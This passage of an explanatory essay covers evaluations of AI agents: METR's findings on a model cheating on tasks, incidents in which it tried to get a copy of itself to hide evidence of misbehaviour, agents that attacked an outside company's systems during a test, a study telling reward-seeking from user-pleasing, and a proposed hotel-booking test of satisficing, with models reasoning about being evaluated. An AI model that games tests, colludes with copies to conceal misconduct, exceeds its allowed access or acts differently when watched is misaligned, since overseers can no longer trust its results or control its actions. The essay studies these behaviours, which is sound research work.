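METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. The technology news site The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were meant to take 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

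Cheating doesn't show that the model was maximizing. An agent that accepts the first plan that passes the tests might well copy the answer, because that is often the shortest plan. The company that bought its competitors to double its sales behaved in much the same way. The worry is that training has made a satisficer consider such plans earlier in its search. Selection for achievement would do this wherever the trainers' tests rewarded cheating and nobody noticed.

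METR cautioned that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait. METR evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account, although METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, but warned that a future model with a much cleaner record might simply be better at avoiding detection.

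In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a test attacked an outside company's computer systems, so the consequences can go beyond a misleading score.

### Working out what a model is aiming for

A model that cheats might be seeking a high score for its own sake, trying to please the user, or following a habit. These explanations predict the same behaviour on most tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers train a model further on invented documents about what different parties want, and observe whose wishes it follows. If its behaviour changes when it comes to believe that the grader wants something new, but not when it comes to believe the same of the user, it is probably seeking the grader's reward.

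To check the method on models whose aims they already knew, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to serve the grader, the user and the leadership. In 54 trials each, these models chose the action that suited their target 67%, 72% and 70% of the time. With so few trials, each figure could be off by about 12 percentage points. After the extra training on invented documents, the rates fell to between 37% and 46%, although the models could still recall what their target wanted.

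Researchers had trained these models to serve one party, but the models acted otherwise in about three trials out of ten, and in more than half after extra training on what the parties wanted. This is a problem for the method, because the extra training was supposed to reveal the models' aim but partly erased it. It also suggests how shallow a trained aim can be. An agent with the drives Omohundro described would try to protect its goal from such changes. These models had no way to do that, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have used one.

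### A test that would separate satisficers from maximizers

None of these studies shows whether a capable agent with a modest goal and plenty of spare resources stops once it has met the goal. BioBlue comes closest, but its simulated systems needed constant adjustment, so the models' task was never finished.

A suitable experiment would resemble the one in which Caplin and colleagues watched students choose among sums of money. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room for under £100 within a mile of a station, and several of the 40 available listings are acceptable. A satisficer would open listings until it found an acceptable one and then book it. A maximizer would keep looking for something cheaper or closer. Caplin and colleagues needed an ingenious payment scheme to discover the order in which students considered their options, but a computer can log every page an agent opens. The log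 would include the order of search, which Simon said his theory couldn't predict.

Researchers could then change one condition at a time. Making each look cheaper would show whether an agent raises its standard, as both Stigler's theory and Simon's principle of the moving standard predict. Lowering the limit to £20, when no honest listing costs less than £60, would show whether the agent reports failure, lowers its standard or tries to get round the booking system. Repeating the test with successive models would show whether more capable agents search for longer when the goal doesn't require it. Researchers could also check what an agent does after booking the room, since one that could never be certain enough of success might keep confirming the reservation or make a second one in case the first fell through.

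Such a test would be cheap to run, but a model may behave differently when it knows someone is testing it. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. If a model thought the hotel task was a test, it might stop wherever it thought the tester wanted it to.
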